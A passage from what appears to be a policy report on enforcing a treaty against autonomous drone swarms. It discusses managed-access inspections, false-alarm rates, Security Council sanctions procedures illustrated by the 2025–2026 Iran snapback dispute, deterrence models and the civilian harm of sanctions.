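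A body founded now would therefore have to rely on declarations, site visits, intelligence and witnesses. These methods also work best for detecting drone factories, so the delay in chip technology matters more for rules on general-purpose models than for rules on drone swarms.

### Military secrecy and managed access

Governments have good reason to keep inspectors away from their weapons. An inspector who learns how a drone recognises a tank also learns how to disguise a tank from it, and may tell an army that expects to face those drones. CNAS identifies this as a general problem for arms control, because a state that reveals enough to reassure a rival can also reveal where to attack.

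Managed access, which lets states protect secrets during inspections, is a partial answer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that receives a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and remove confidential papers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, also lets states protect commercial secrets and information that could help others build nuclear weapons.

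At a drone depot, officials could cover the sensors and let inspectors choose 20 of 1,000 crates to open. The inspectors would have about an 88% chance of opening at least one crate of undeclared warheads if one crate in ten held them, but they would learn nothing about how the drones find targets.

To check software, inspectors could take a drone at random and copy its code onto an isolated computer that both sides had examined. The computer would test whether the code can select a target without a human and report only yes or no. Baker and colleagues discuss similar tests for large AI models. A fixed test reveals very little, but it cannot investigate anything odd. A human examiner could, but would also learn more secrets.

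Managed access deals with secrecy better than with later changes to the software. Repeated surprise visits would make such changes riskier in peacetime, but they could not stop an army from storing the forbidden version and installing it when a war begins.

### False alarms and the evidence for a finding

Even a fairly accurate test can produce more false accusations than correct ones if violations are rare. Suppose inspectors test 100 facilities, 5 of which are breaking the rules. The test catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, it flags 4 violators and 9.5 innocent facilities, so only about 30% of the flagged facilities are violators.

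If the inspectors apply a second, independent test with the same error rates to the flagged facilities, it would flag 3.2 of the 4 violators and 0.95 of the 9.5 innocent facilities. About 77% of the facilities that fail both tests would then be real violators. A third such test would raise the figure to about 96%.

| Tests failed | Violators flagged | Innocent facilities flagged | Share of flagged facilities that are violators | Violators missed |
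|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 1 |
| Two | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% | 1.8 |
| Three | 2.56 | about 0.1 | 96% | 2.44 |

Requiring a facility to fail more tests before a finding reduces false findings but misses more violators. With three tests, almost half of the violators avoid a finding. Making the second test more accurate works better than adding a third. If a thorough inspection also catches 80% of violators but wrongly flags only 1% of innocent facilities, about 97% of the facilities that fail both the first test and the inspection are real violators. The body then misses an average of 1.8 violators, compared with 2.44 under three tests.

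The calculation depends on the tests being independent. A weather-forecasting centre uses a lot of electricity and therefore gives off a lot of heat, so it might fail both an infrared test and a power-meter test. If half of the facilities wrongly flagged by the first test also failed the second, only about 40% of those that failed both would be violators. Reports from two intelligence agencies are likewise not independent if both repeat the same informant's story.

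A single warning should therefore lead to questions or an inspection, never to a finding. Even two independent warnings of this quality would be too weak to justify sanctions, because almost one in four accused states would be innocent. Before making a finding, the body should require a different and more reliable kind of evidence, such as undeclared warheads that its own inspectors have counted.

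Baker and colleagues describe steps a verifier could take between a warning and a finding. It could ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site more closely, request more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows, or demand a temporary shutdown of data centres. They also mention partial penalties, which could discourage a state from committing many small violations that are each hard to prove. But when only 30% of warnings are correct, these penalties would mostly fall on innocent states.

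A false alarm can be more dangerous on the eve of a conflict. CNAS gives the example of an army that improves its software at that point and sets off a monitoring device. Its rivals might conclude that it had broken the agreement and abandon their own restraint. A short, confidential period for the army to explain the update would reduce this danger, though it would also give a real violator more time.

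All of this assumes the accused state admits the inspectors. If it turns them away, as Iran has done, the body cannot carry out the second test. It could still treat the refusal as a violation of procedure, which needs no evidence about the weapon. Suspending the state's vote would put pressure on it, and the body would not have to claim it had proved what the state was hiding.

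## Authorising sanctions and keeping them monitored

A state would lose little money if the body suspended its vote. To apply economic pressure, the body would need the cooperation of the governments that control trade and banking, and only the UN Security Council can oblige all of them to act. The dispute over Iran in 2025 and 2026 tested nearly every part of the Council's sanctions procedure.

### From an inspector's report to a binding decision

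Suppose inspectors count 10,000 undeclared armed drones in a member state and confirm that the drones coordinate and choose their own targets. The case would then pass through four stages:

1. The inspectorate sends its evidence to the governing board, together with the accused state's explanation.
2. The board votes on a finding of non-compliance.
3. The board reports the finding to the Security Council.
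4. The Council decides whether to impose sanctions under Articles 39 and 41 of the UN Charter.

The IAEA's handling of Iran shows how a case can stall between a finding of non-compliance and the report to the UN Security Council. The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Under the agency's Statute, the board "shall report" such a finding to the Security Council, but it can choose when. According to *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article from ABP Live, the board put off the report three times and voted for it only on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. An AI treaty could set a deadline for such reports, for example 30 days.

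Under Article 39, the UN Security Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then lets it order measures short of armed force, including a complete or partial halt to economic relations, and Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry them out. Breaking the AI treaty would not automatically meet the test in Article 39. The Council makes a political judgement, so it could ignore a well-proven violation or act on a threat that the AI regulatory body had never investigated.

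A binding decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no vote against from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). A permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision. It can also vote on sanctions against itself, because the Charter's duty to abstain covers only the peaceful settlement of disputes. If the body found that a permanent member had built a forbidden swarm, that state could therefore veto any Council sanctions in response.

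When the five permanent members agree, the Council can act quickly. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later. The IAEA's board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, but the Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006.

### Sanctions committees and panels of experts

The Council usually sets up a sanctions committee to oversee each set of sanctions. All 15 Council members sit on it, and it decides by consensus. It keeps the list of people and companies whose assets states must freeze, rules on requests for exemptions, and reports to the Council. It has no police or customs officers, so it depends on national governments to enforce the sanctions.

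Many committees also have a panel of experts. *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*, an October 2026 statement by the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, lists three tasks for a panel: advising on how to make sanctions more effective, reporting on how states apply or evade them, and helping the committee with its work. A panel relies on documents, interviews, wreckage and whatever governments agree to show it, because it cannot search ships or compel witnesses. The Libya panel relied on such evidence when it traced the Kargu-2.

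In the drone case, a panel might trace motors from a captured drone to a distributor in a third country. The committee could then add the distributor to its list, and every state would have to freeze the company's assets. Without the panel, the committee would depend on evidence from governments, many of which have a stake in the case.

### How the snapback clause gets round a veto

In a 2015 deal with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions. Western governments expected Russia or China to veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so the negotiators added a snapback clause, which the Council adopted in resolution 2231.

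The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* explains that the snapback clause has the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, instead of whether to impose sanctions. Once a participant in the Iran nuclear deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance", the Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it does not, the old sanctions return.

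Governments that want Security Council sanctions normally need nine votes and no veto, but snapback puts that requirement on the governments that want to prevent sanctions. Russia and China cannot veto the return of sanctions because the Council never votes on it, while the United States, France or the United Kingdom can veto any attempt to keep the relief.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback clause against Iran in August 2025. The Security Council voted on a draft to continue sanctions relief on 19 September, and a week later on a Russian and Chinese draft to extend it by six months. Each draft got only four votes, so the Western members did not need to use their vetoes. The sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. They include an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on trade in missile technology.

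### The legal dispute

Russia and China deny that any of this had legal effect. At a Council meeting in March 2026, the Russian delegate argued that the United States had left the deal in 2018 and so could not use its clause. He added that Britain, France and Germany had also lost that right through "chronic violations" of the deal and the resolution. China's delegate also blamed the American withdrawal for the crisis and condemned the US and Israeli attacks on Iran.

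The point about the United States is sound but does not settle the matter. When the first Trump administration tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most of the Council, including Britain and France, refused to recognise the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant in the Iran nuclear deal, whereas the three European states were still participants in 2025.

The complaint about their conduct has some basis. In October 2023 they kept missile-related sanctions that the deal had scheduled them to lift, citing Iran's violations. France's delegate nevertheless told the Council in March that his country had never broken its obligations. More importantly, resolution 2231 lets a participant notify the Council if it believes there has been significant non-performance, whatever the participant's own conduct.

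Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports the other objection, Russia's claim that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council then finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. The resolution did set that date, but it would not expire if the old sanctions had already returned. If the snapback was valid, they had returned three weeks earlier. The expiry argument can therefore succeed only if the argument about the Europeans' conduct does.

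The Western reading fits the text better, but the Council has no judge to decide between the two. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for a non-binding advisory opinion. Meanwhile, a Chinese or Russian company can trade with Iran without breaking the law as its own government reads it. An AI treaty with a similar clause should specify who may trigger it and whether past conduct matters, and name a court that must rule on any challenge within a few weeks.

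### A committee without a chair

The snapback also restored the 1737 Committee, which had overseen the sanctions on Iran from 2006 until the nuclear deal. Council members agree each year on who will chair their committees and working groups. Russia and China could not prevent the committee's legal return, but they kept it from working by refusing to accept any chair for it, because they say it does not exist.

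The Council did not settle the Iran post separately, so the dispute held up the other appointments. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that by August 2026 the Council had gone eight months without agreed chairs. Shamala Kandiah Thompson, director of the research organisation Security Council Report, called this the longest such gap since the practice began in 1979. Several bodies unrelated to Iran could not work at full capacity. One of them, a working group on children in armed conflict, could not adopt conclusions and built up a backlog of country reports.

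Thompson proposed "decoupling" the uncontested posts from the disputed ones, according to Gungor (2026), in *UN director warns of record institutional impasse in Security Council*. Pakistan's delegate had suggested the same in March. The change would let the other committees work again but leave the Iran committee without a chair.

The 1737 Committee is supposed to report to the UN Security Council every 90 days. By 10 September 2026, a year after its return, it had not met, and Russia and China had blocked its work for four quarters in a row, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

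Its panel of experts had a mandate but no members. The UN Secretariat proposed eight candidates in April 2026, and Russia and China rejected all of them, diplomats told The National.

### The referral and the veto of September 2026

The IAEA's board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Council, for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The sanctions had already been back for almost a year, so the referral mainly added a recent, formal finding from the inspectors' organisation. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), because Russia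 and China could block any Council action.

On 17 September, the Council voted on a United States request to extend the expert panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the extension, ending the panel before it had investigated anything.

The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, said the panel would have exposed forbidden defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. Her government claims that Iran exported arms to Russia and that Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. If these claims are true, Russia vetoed an investigation of its own conduct. But they come from one party to the dispute, and the panel was the only UN body whose job was to check them.

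The sanctions remain in force, according to the British government, and bind every UN member. The referral also allowed the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, to address the Council. He said on 27 October that inspectors still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, including about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. He added that remote monitoring had shown no sign of Iran repairing the bombed sites, but that "nothing replaces access" (Arab News, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*).

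Even that meeting began with a vote on whether to hold it. According to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), 11 members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The same votes had ended the panel, but here they were enough to open the meeting because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions.

| Decision on Iran | Rule | Result |
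|---|---|---|
| Report Iran to the Council | Majority vote of the IAEA's board | Passed, 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions |
| Restore the old sanctions | Automatic unless the Council votes to continue relief | Sanctions returned |
| Hold a Council meeting | Nine votes, no veto | Passed, 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions |
| Appoint a committee chair | Agreement of all 15 members | Blocked |
| Appoint the experts | No objection from any member | Blocked |
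| Extend the panel's mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Failed, 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions |

The negotiators of 2015 protected the return of sanctions from a veto but not the appointment of the people who would monitor them.

The length of a mandate also affects how easily a permanent member can end it. The sanctions on Iran have no end date, so Russia and China would need a new resolution to lift them, and the United States could veto it. The panel's mandate ran for only a year, so a single veto of its renewal was enough to end it. Sanctions with an end date can lapse in the same way, as the Council's sanctions on Mali did in 2023 after Russia vetoed their renewal.

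### The North Korea panel and its replacement

Russia had used the same method in March 2024, when it vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, ending 14 years of UN expert reporting. According to Kenyon's (2026) personal blog post, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, the panel's last report runs to about 600 pages and documents several violations that Russia committed with North Korea. The panel also noted that Russia had stopped publishing trade data in April 2022, which made the scale of the trade hard to judge.

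In October 2024, 11 governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. It estimated that Russian ships had carried up to 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition from North Korea in 2024. North Korea had also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles and more than 11,000 soldiers that year, while Russia supplied air-defence equipment, jamming equipment and more refined oil than the UN allows. Both governments had already confirmed the deployment of soldiers in April 2025.

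A second report, in October 2025, covered cybercrime and North Korean programmers who work for foreign companies under false identities. It estimated that North Korea stole about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025.

The team has shown that governments can keep publishing detailed evidence after a veto. But its findings are easier to dismiss than the UN panel's, because its members are the United States and American allies, whereas the panel included a Russian and a Chinese expert. The team also does not work for a UN sanctions committee, so when it names a company, each member government has to decide under its own laws whether to freeze that company's assets.

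The Iran panel may get a similar replacement. After the September vote, the French ambassador said France would study how to ensure that states enforce the sanctions, and Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) names a team on the North Korean model as one possibility. On 1 October the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, announced an independent multilateral panel to report on compliance with the Iran sanctions, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* noted that he did not explain how it would work.

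### Three routes for sanctions over AI weapons

The body's members could ask the Security Council to impose sanctions, write automatic penalties into their treaty, or leave sanctions to a coalition of willing states.

| | Security Council | Automatic treaty penalties | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Strongest: the Charter obliges all UN members | Strong against members, which consented in advance; weaker against outsiders | Clear for refusing arms or aid; disputed for breaking trade commitments |
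| Speed | From five days to never | Set by the treaty, such as 30 days after a finding | Days to months, as each government decides |
| Coverage | All UN members | Members of the treaty | Members of the coalition |
| Exposure to a veto | Complete | None, if the treaty leaves the Council out | None at the UN, but some members have vetoes of their own |

The Council is the best route when no permanent member protects the accused. In November 2026 it renewed its sanctions on Yemen's Houthi militia without objection and extended the expert panel's mandate to December 2027. The panel is also to list dual-use drone components, and the Council intends to decide by 11 January what states must do to keep them from the militia, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile*. A body for AI weapons would want very similar controls against a secret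 swarm programme. But the Houthis are a militia, not a government that supplies Russia with drones. Locetta said in September that even on Yemen, some Council members had delayed or refused the appointment of experts.

Snapback only restores sanctions that the Council imposed earlier, so it cannot free the body from a veto when a state builds its first swarm. It would be more useful after the Council has lifted sanctions in exchange for a state dismantling its swarm, because the sanctions could return if the state started again. The Council could also decide in advance that sanctions will follow any finding by the body unless the Council votes to stop them. But all five permanent members would have to let a resolution to do this pass, and in 2015 they accepted such a rule for only one country and for ten years.

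Automatic penalties avoid the Council. Members would all agree to stop licensing listed drones, parts and AI chips to an offender 30 days after a finding against it. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for writing trade restrictions into a treaty, since it bars its parties from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties. Penalties against a state that never joined would be harder to defend, because members might owe it open trade under World Trade Organization rules. They would then have to rely on the exception for essential security interests, which the organization's panels can review.

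Automatic penalties could also punish an innocent state after a wrong finding, so the accused state should be able to appeal within the 30 days, and the board should be able to vote to suspend the penalties. A guilty state might leave the treaty before the penalties begin; North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Members could agree that withdrawal takes effect only after a year and does not cancel penalties for earlier violations. They would probably accept automatic limits on weapons sales more readily than an automatic halt to all trade, because governments rarely promise in advance to give up that much income.

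A coalition needs no permission from the UN, and its members can choose harsher measures than a treaty would require. International law leaves governments free to refuse arms sales, aid or visas. It is less clear whether they may freeze another state's assets or break a trade agreement. A state directly injured by the target's violation may respond with such countermeasures, but in 2001 the UN's International Law Commission left open whether other states may do so too. Russia, China and many developing countries regard sanctions without the Security Council's approval as illegal, so the target could probably still buy from them. Members can also veto a coalition's sanctions. The European Union, for example, needs all 27 members to agree.

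For AI weapons, automatic but narrow treaty penalties are the best first response. They can begin within weeks, and they stop the sale of goods the offender needs. The body would still refer each case to the Security Council, since only the Council can bind states outside the treaty. If a permanent member used its veto, a coalition could add financial sanctions.

Whichever route they choose, the members should keep the monitoring of sanctions within the body. Its investigators could have a permanent mandate, and the director could appoint them without the board approving each name. If the members could not agree on a committee chair by a fixed date, the post could go to the next state in alphabetical order. Russia and China would then be unable to block the investigators as they did over Iran, but that would also give them a reason to refuse to join.

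## Choosing sanctions that could change a state's decision

Whichever route the members take, they still have to choose which trade to cut off. They could ban selling drones to a country or buying its copper. A government that builds its own drones would barely notice the first ban, but if copper is its main export, the second could empty its treasury.

### Three aims and the measures that suit them

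Sanctions can aim to change a government's decision, to deny it the means to carry out that decision, or to condemn it. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions*, which compares 56 episodes of UN sanctions, calls these aims coercing, constraining and signalling.

Sanctions meant to change a government's decision have to hurt it enough that it prefers to stop. Sanctions meant to deny it the means only have to keep motors, chips or money away from the programme, whatever its leaders think. Sanctions meant as condemnation are partly a message to other governments that might want the same weapon, and that message carries more weight when the states imposing the sanctions give up trade of their own.

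Changing a state's decision is the hardest goal for sanctions to achieve. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work?*, report that UN sanctions meant to change behaviour worked about 10% of the time, against 27% for those meant to constrain a state or send a signal. A chip ban that fails to change a dictator's decision may still delay his weapon swarm by two years, so members should say beforehand which result they want. Sabatini and Isard (2025) warn that competing goals and exaggerated language create expectations that sanctions cannot meet.

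| Measure | What it stops | Aim it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms embargo | Sales of weapons to the target state | Condemning, and denying finished weapons | The target may build its own |
| Denial of chips and cloud computing | Purchases of AI chips and rental of computing power | Denying the means to train and run large models | Small chips for drones are easy to find elsewhere |
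| Asset freeze | Use of money and property abroad by named people and firms | Denying the means, and condemning individuals | Owners can move money early or hide behind front companies |
| Banking exclusion | Payments between the target's banks and foreign ones | Changing the decision | It also stops payments for food and medicine |
| Sectoral trade ban | Trade in one industry, such as oil or copper | Changing the decision | Workers lose their income, and other countries may buy the goods |
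| Secondary sanctions | Dealings between third-country firms and the target | Making the other measures harder to evade | They anger governments whose help the body needs |
| Loss of the body's own benefits | Votes, shared technology and faster licences | Condemning, and changing the decision of a state that values membership | A state that has left the body loses nothing |

An arms embargo, the obvious response to a forbidden weapon, achieves little alone. *Watson panel evaluates U.N. sanctions* (2013), an article about research into UN sanctions in the Brown Daily Herald, a student newspaper, says that arms embargoes were ineffective in isolation, while commodity bans appeared highly effective. A commodity ban takes away income that the government could otherwise spend on weapons.

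When an embargo begins, a company that sells cloud computing or access to a model can cut a ministry off the same day, but chips the ministry has already received keep working. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity checks on buyers of computing power as part of a plan to halt very large training runs. Similar checks could expose a front company that rents servers for a weapons ministry.

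Banking exclusion restricts much more of a state's trade. In 2012 the European Union made SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries payment messages between banks, disconnect the Iranian banks it had sanctioned. Companies then had trouble paying for ordinary Iranian goods, even when no rule prohibited the purchase.

The quickest sanction is for the body to withdraw its own benefits, because no outside government has to agree. This would only influence members that value those benefits. Fast licences for civilian chips, or help defending cities against drones, would give a government something to lose.

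### When a threat deters

A simple model shows what a threat needs in order to deter. Let B be the programme's value to the government and C the cost that sanctions would impose on it, in the same units. Let p be the chance that someone detects the programme, and q the chance that sanctions follow. A government that goes ahead can expect to lose p × q × C, so the threat deters it when

p × q × C > B

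Suppose that B = 10, C = 40 and p = 0.6. If q = 0.7, the expected cost is 0.6 × 0.7 × 40 = 16.8, and the threat deters. If q = 0.3, perhaps because a permanent member of the Security Council protects the government, the expected cost falls to 7.2 and the threat fails, even though the sanctions are equally harsh.

With these figures, q has to exceed about 0.42. Members who cannot raise q could try harsher sanctions instead, but at q = 0.3 they would need C above 55. Better inspections also help. At q = 0.3, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the expected cost from 7.2 to 10.8 if C stayed at 40, but only to 8.1 if C fell to 30.

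The calculation assumes that a government which keeps the rules will not be sanctioned. If it faces a chance f of sanctions anyway, because of a false alarm or an unrelated dispute, keeping the rules saves it only (p × q − f) × C. With q = 0.7 and f = 0.2, that is 0.22 × 40 = 8.8, which is less than B. Punishing innocent states is therefore not only unjust but also weakens the threat against guilty ones.

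### When a state gives up a weapon it already has

A state already under sanctions faces a different choice. If it keeps the programme, it keeps B and goes on paying C. If it gives the programme up, it loses B for certain, but the sanctions end only with probability r, the chance that relief follows and lasts. It therefore gives up the programme only if

r × C > B

With C still at 40, r = 0.2 makes the expected relief worth 8, so the government keeps a programme worth 10. With r = 0.5, the relief is worth 20, and the government does better to give the programme up. The break-even point is r = 0.25.

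Harsher sanctions can make up for a weak promise if r stays the same. Doubling C to 80 at r = 0.2, for example, would raise the expected relief to 16. But raising C may also lower r. *The Art of Coercion*, a history of pressure on the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable make the promise to stop less believable. Suppose a parliament writes sanctions into a law that only parliament can repeal. If that raises C to 60 but cuts r to 0.15, the expected relief is only 9.

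Iraq in the 1990s is the book's clearest example. Its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Later American decisions gave other governments reason for the same doubt. CNAS (2019) cites the air campaign that overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, eight years after he gave up his weapons programmes, and the American exit from the Iran deal in 2018 despite evidence that Iran was complying.

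A sender's power and its reputation for restraint both affect whether a target believes its promises, according to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. A new body would have no reputation at first, so it would have to rely on its rules. *The Art of Coercion* suggests three remedies that its designers could adapt:

- Keep demands apart. If members sanction a state for both a drone swarm and the jailing of journalists, the state may expect the sanctions to continue after it scraps the swarm. Each demand should have its own penalty.
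- Control the governments that could spoil the bargain. Before sanctions begin, coalition members should agree on who can confirm compliance, and promise to lift their own measures when that happens.
- Share what the inspectors already know. A government may hide an old laboratory for fear that admitting it will bring new penalties. It has less to fear if the inspectors show that they know about the laboratory, and if a full declaration within 60 days brings no extra sanctions.

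A later government can break a promise of sanctions relief, as the United States did with Iran. But in the example, the target only needs to believe that relief has a better than one-in-four chance of lasting.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats a country as one person who bears the whole cost of sanctions. In practice, leaders often pass that cost to the public. If they bear only half of it, the expected cost in the first deterrence example falls from 16.8 to 8.4, and the threat no longer works. Authoritarian governments can also shift the losses onto their opponents and reward their supporters, as Biersteker and van Bergeijk say happened in Iraq. Asset freezes and travel bans are partly an attempt to make decision-makers bear the consequences themselves, but a leader who keeps no money abroad may not care.

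The value a government places on keeping the weapon (B) can also change. People who approve of the weapon may rally behind their government, which makes it harder for the leaders to give it up. A government that thinks its rivals are about to attack may put an almost unlimited value on the programme. Some leaders take the risk of holding out even when they expect to lose, especially if they fear they would be killed after giving in.

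B and C can also change over time. A target that expects sanctions stockpiles parts and looks for new suppliers, so C falls. Meanwhile, its programme gets closer to a usable weapon, so B may rise. According to Biersteker and van Bergeijk, about 40% of the sanctions that change behaviour do so in their first year. They also think that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, so the model is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting what a particular government will do. Under the model, for example, sanctions that do twice the harm but offer no way to get them lifted may be less effective than milder ones with a believable promise of relief.

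### Evasion through third countries

A ban by some countries creates an opportunity for firms in others. *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) describes how North Korea has withstood years of sanctions by exploiting lax enforcement in China, which accounts for more than 80% of its trade, and by running a worldwide network of front companies. Iran likewise sold more oil to China after the United States restored sanctions.

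Evasion lowers C. In the example with q = 0.7, the threat needs a C of at least 24 to deter, so it fails if the target can replace more than about 40% of what it would lose. Replacement trade that costs more, arrives late or requires a smuggler's commission makes up for only part of the lost value.

Secondary sanctions are the strongest answer to evasion. The sanctioning state tells foreign banks and companies that they can do business with it or with the target, but not both. A firm that sells mostly to the United States will usually drop a small customer under sanctions. But Millar and colleagues report that German officials called American secondary sanctions an unacceptable attack on European sovereignty. Jacob Lew, a former US treasury secretary, warned in 2019 that allies were looking for ways around the dollar-based financial system. If the allies succeed, future sanctions will hurt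 less.

A body that depends on broad membership should use secondary sanctions only against firms that knowingly supply a sanctioned state's weapons programme and ignore a warning. Punishing every foreign company that trades with that state would turn those companies' governments against the body.

### Banks that refuse lawful trade

Even trade that sanctions permit can stop if banks refuse to handle it. In 2014 BNP Paribas, a French bank, agreed to pay the United States almost $9 billion for processing payments on behalf of Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, which made other banks more wary of such business.

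Suppose a bank earns $500 for handling a payment for medicine. If it sees a 1-in-100,000 chance that the payment will lead to a $100 million penalty, the expected loss is $1,000, twice the fee. It is sensible for the bank to refuse, although no rule requires it to and patients may go without the medicine.

A written exemption helps only if it covers payments as well as goods. In December 2022 the Security Council adopted resolution 2664, a standing exemption from its asset freezes for humanitarian aid and other activities that support basic human needs. The text, quoted in Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024), expressly permits the "processing or payment of funds" for these purposes by certain humanitarian organisations.

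India abstained because it feared that terrorist groups would use the exemption to raise money. In response, the resolution requires aid organisations to make "reasonable efforts" to keep aid from people under sanctions, as the Carnegie Endowment explains. The Council first applied the exemption to the Islamic State and al-Qaida sanctions for two years, then extended it indefinitely in December 2024.

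The International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024) notes that the exemption applies only to asset freezes and to specified categories of organisation. An ordinary importer of insulin may not qualify, and the resolution does not bind governments when they impose their own sanctions. A treaty for AI weapons could write the exemption into every measure and let any supplier of listed goods use it.

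### How much harm sanctions do to civilians

Sanctions can kill people. They reduce government revenue, which leaves less to spend on clinics, and foreign currency earnings, which leaves less to spend on imported medicine. They also make it harder for aid organisations to move money and supplies.

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. It estimates that unilateral sanctions by the United States or the European Union caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (plausible range 368,000 to 761,000), or about 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries. Economic sanctions raised infant mortality by about 6% in their first three years and by more than 10% from the seventh year on.

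The estimate rests on observational data, and countries under sanctions often also suffer from war or bad government. Rodríguez and colleagues used several statistical methods to separate these causes, but they cannot rule out that some other difference explains part of the result. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank, funded the work. In Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence*, other economists rejected an earlier estimate, co-written by Weisbrot, that sanctions on Venezuela had caused more than 40,000 deaths, because they found that its method could not establish the cause.

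Other research supports the direction of the finding, though not the exact number. CEPR's *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions* reviews 20 cross-country comparisons, 19 of which found significant harm on measures such as income, nutrition, child mortality or human rights.

The evidence on UN sanctions conflicts, so a designer cannot assume that a UN mandate makes sanctions harmless. Rodríguez and colleagues detected no effect on mortality but caution that their data do not exclude a large one. *Sanctioned to Death?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2021) found that an average episode of UN sanctions shortened life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 years for American sanctions. Its data cover 98 poorer countries and end in 2012, so the broad UN embargoes of the 1990s may have more influence on the result.

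In a country of 30 million people where 200,000 die each year, a 3.6% rise in deaths would mean about 7,200 more deaths a year. In the earlier illustration, a swarm of 10,000 drones that lost only a tenth to defences killed 4,500 people. A year of broad sanctions could therefore kill more people than the attack they are meant to prevent. The comparison is rough, since a swarm can attack repeatedly and a failure to respond may encourage other states to build one. But the attack may never happen, while the sanctions would begin to harm people at once.

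### A graduated schedule for one violator

Suppose this country is an invented member state, Arvania, which earns most of its foreign currency from copper. Inspectors find that it has secretly built a forbidden swarm of 10,000 drones. The members could use a schedule like this one, in which the days count from the board's finding of non-compliance:

| Step | Trigger | Measures | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
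| 1 | Before any finding, Arvania refuses an inspection for 14 days | Loss of its vote and of faster licences for civilian chips | The body |
| 2 | Day 30 | No licences for drones, listed parts or AI chips; no cloud computing for the defence ministry and its contractors | All treaty members, automatically |
| 3 | Day 90, if inspectors have not been able to seal the drones | Asset freezes and travel bans for the drone makers and the officials in charge | The Security Council or, if it is blocked, a coalition |
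| 4 | Day 180, if Arvania is still building drones or hiding them | A ban on copper from the state mining company; exclusion of the banks that finance the programme | The Security Council or a coalition |
| 5 | A foreign firm keeps supplying the programme 30 days after a warning | Secondary sanctions on that firm alone | A coalition |

The early steps mainly deny Arvania the means to expand the swarm and keep it working, and probably would not change its decision. If steps 1 to 3 cause Arvania losses of 8 in the model's units, even certain relief would be worth less than a programme valued at 10. If step 4 raises the total to 40, relief with r = 0.5 is worth 20. Arvania's decision therefore depends mostly on the prospect of step 4, and members gain more if Arvania gives in on day 170 than if they have to carry out that step.

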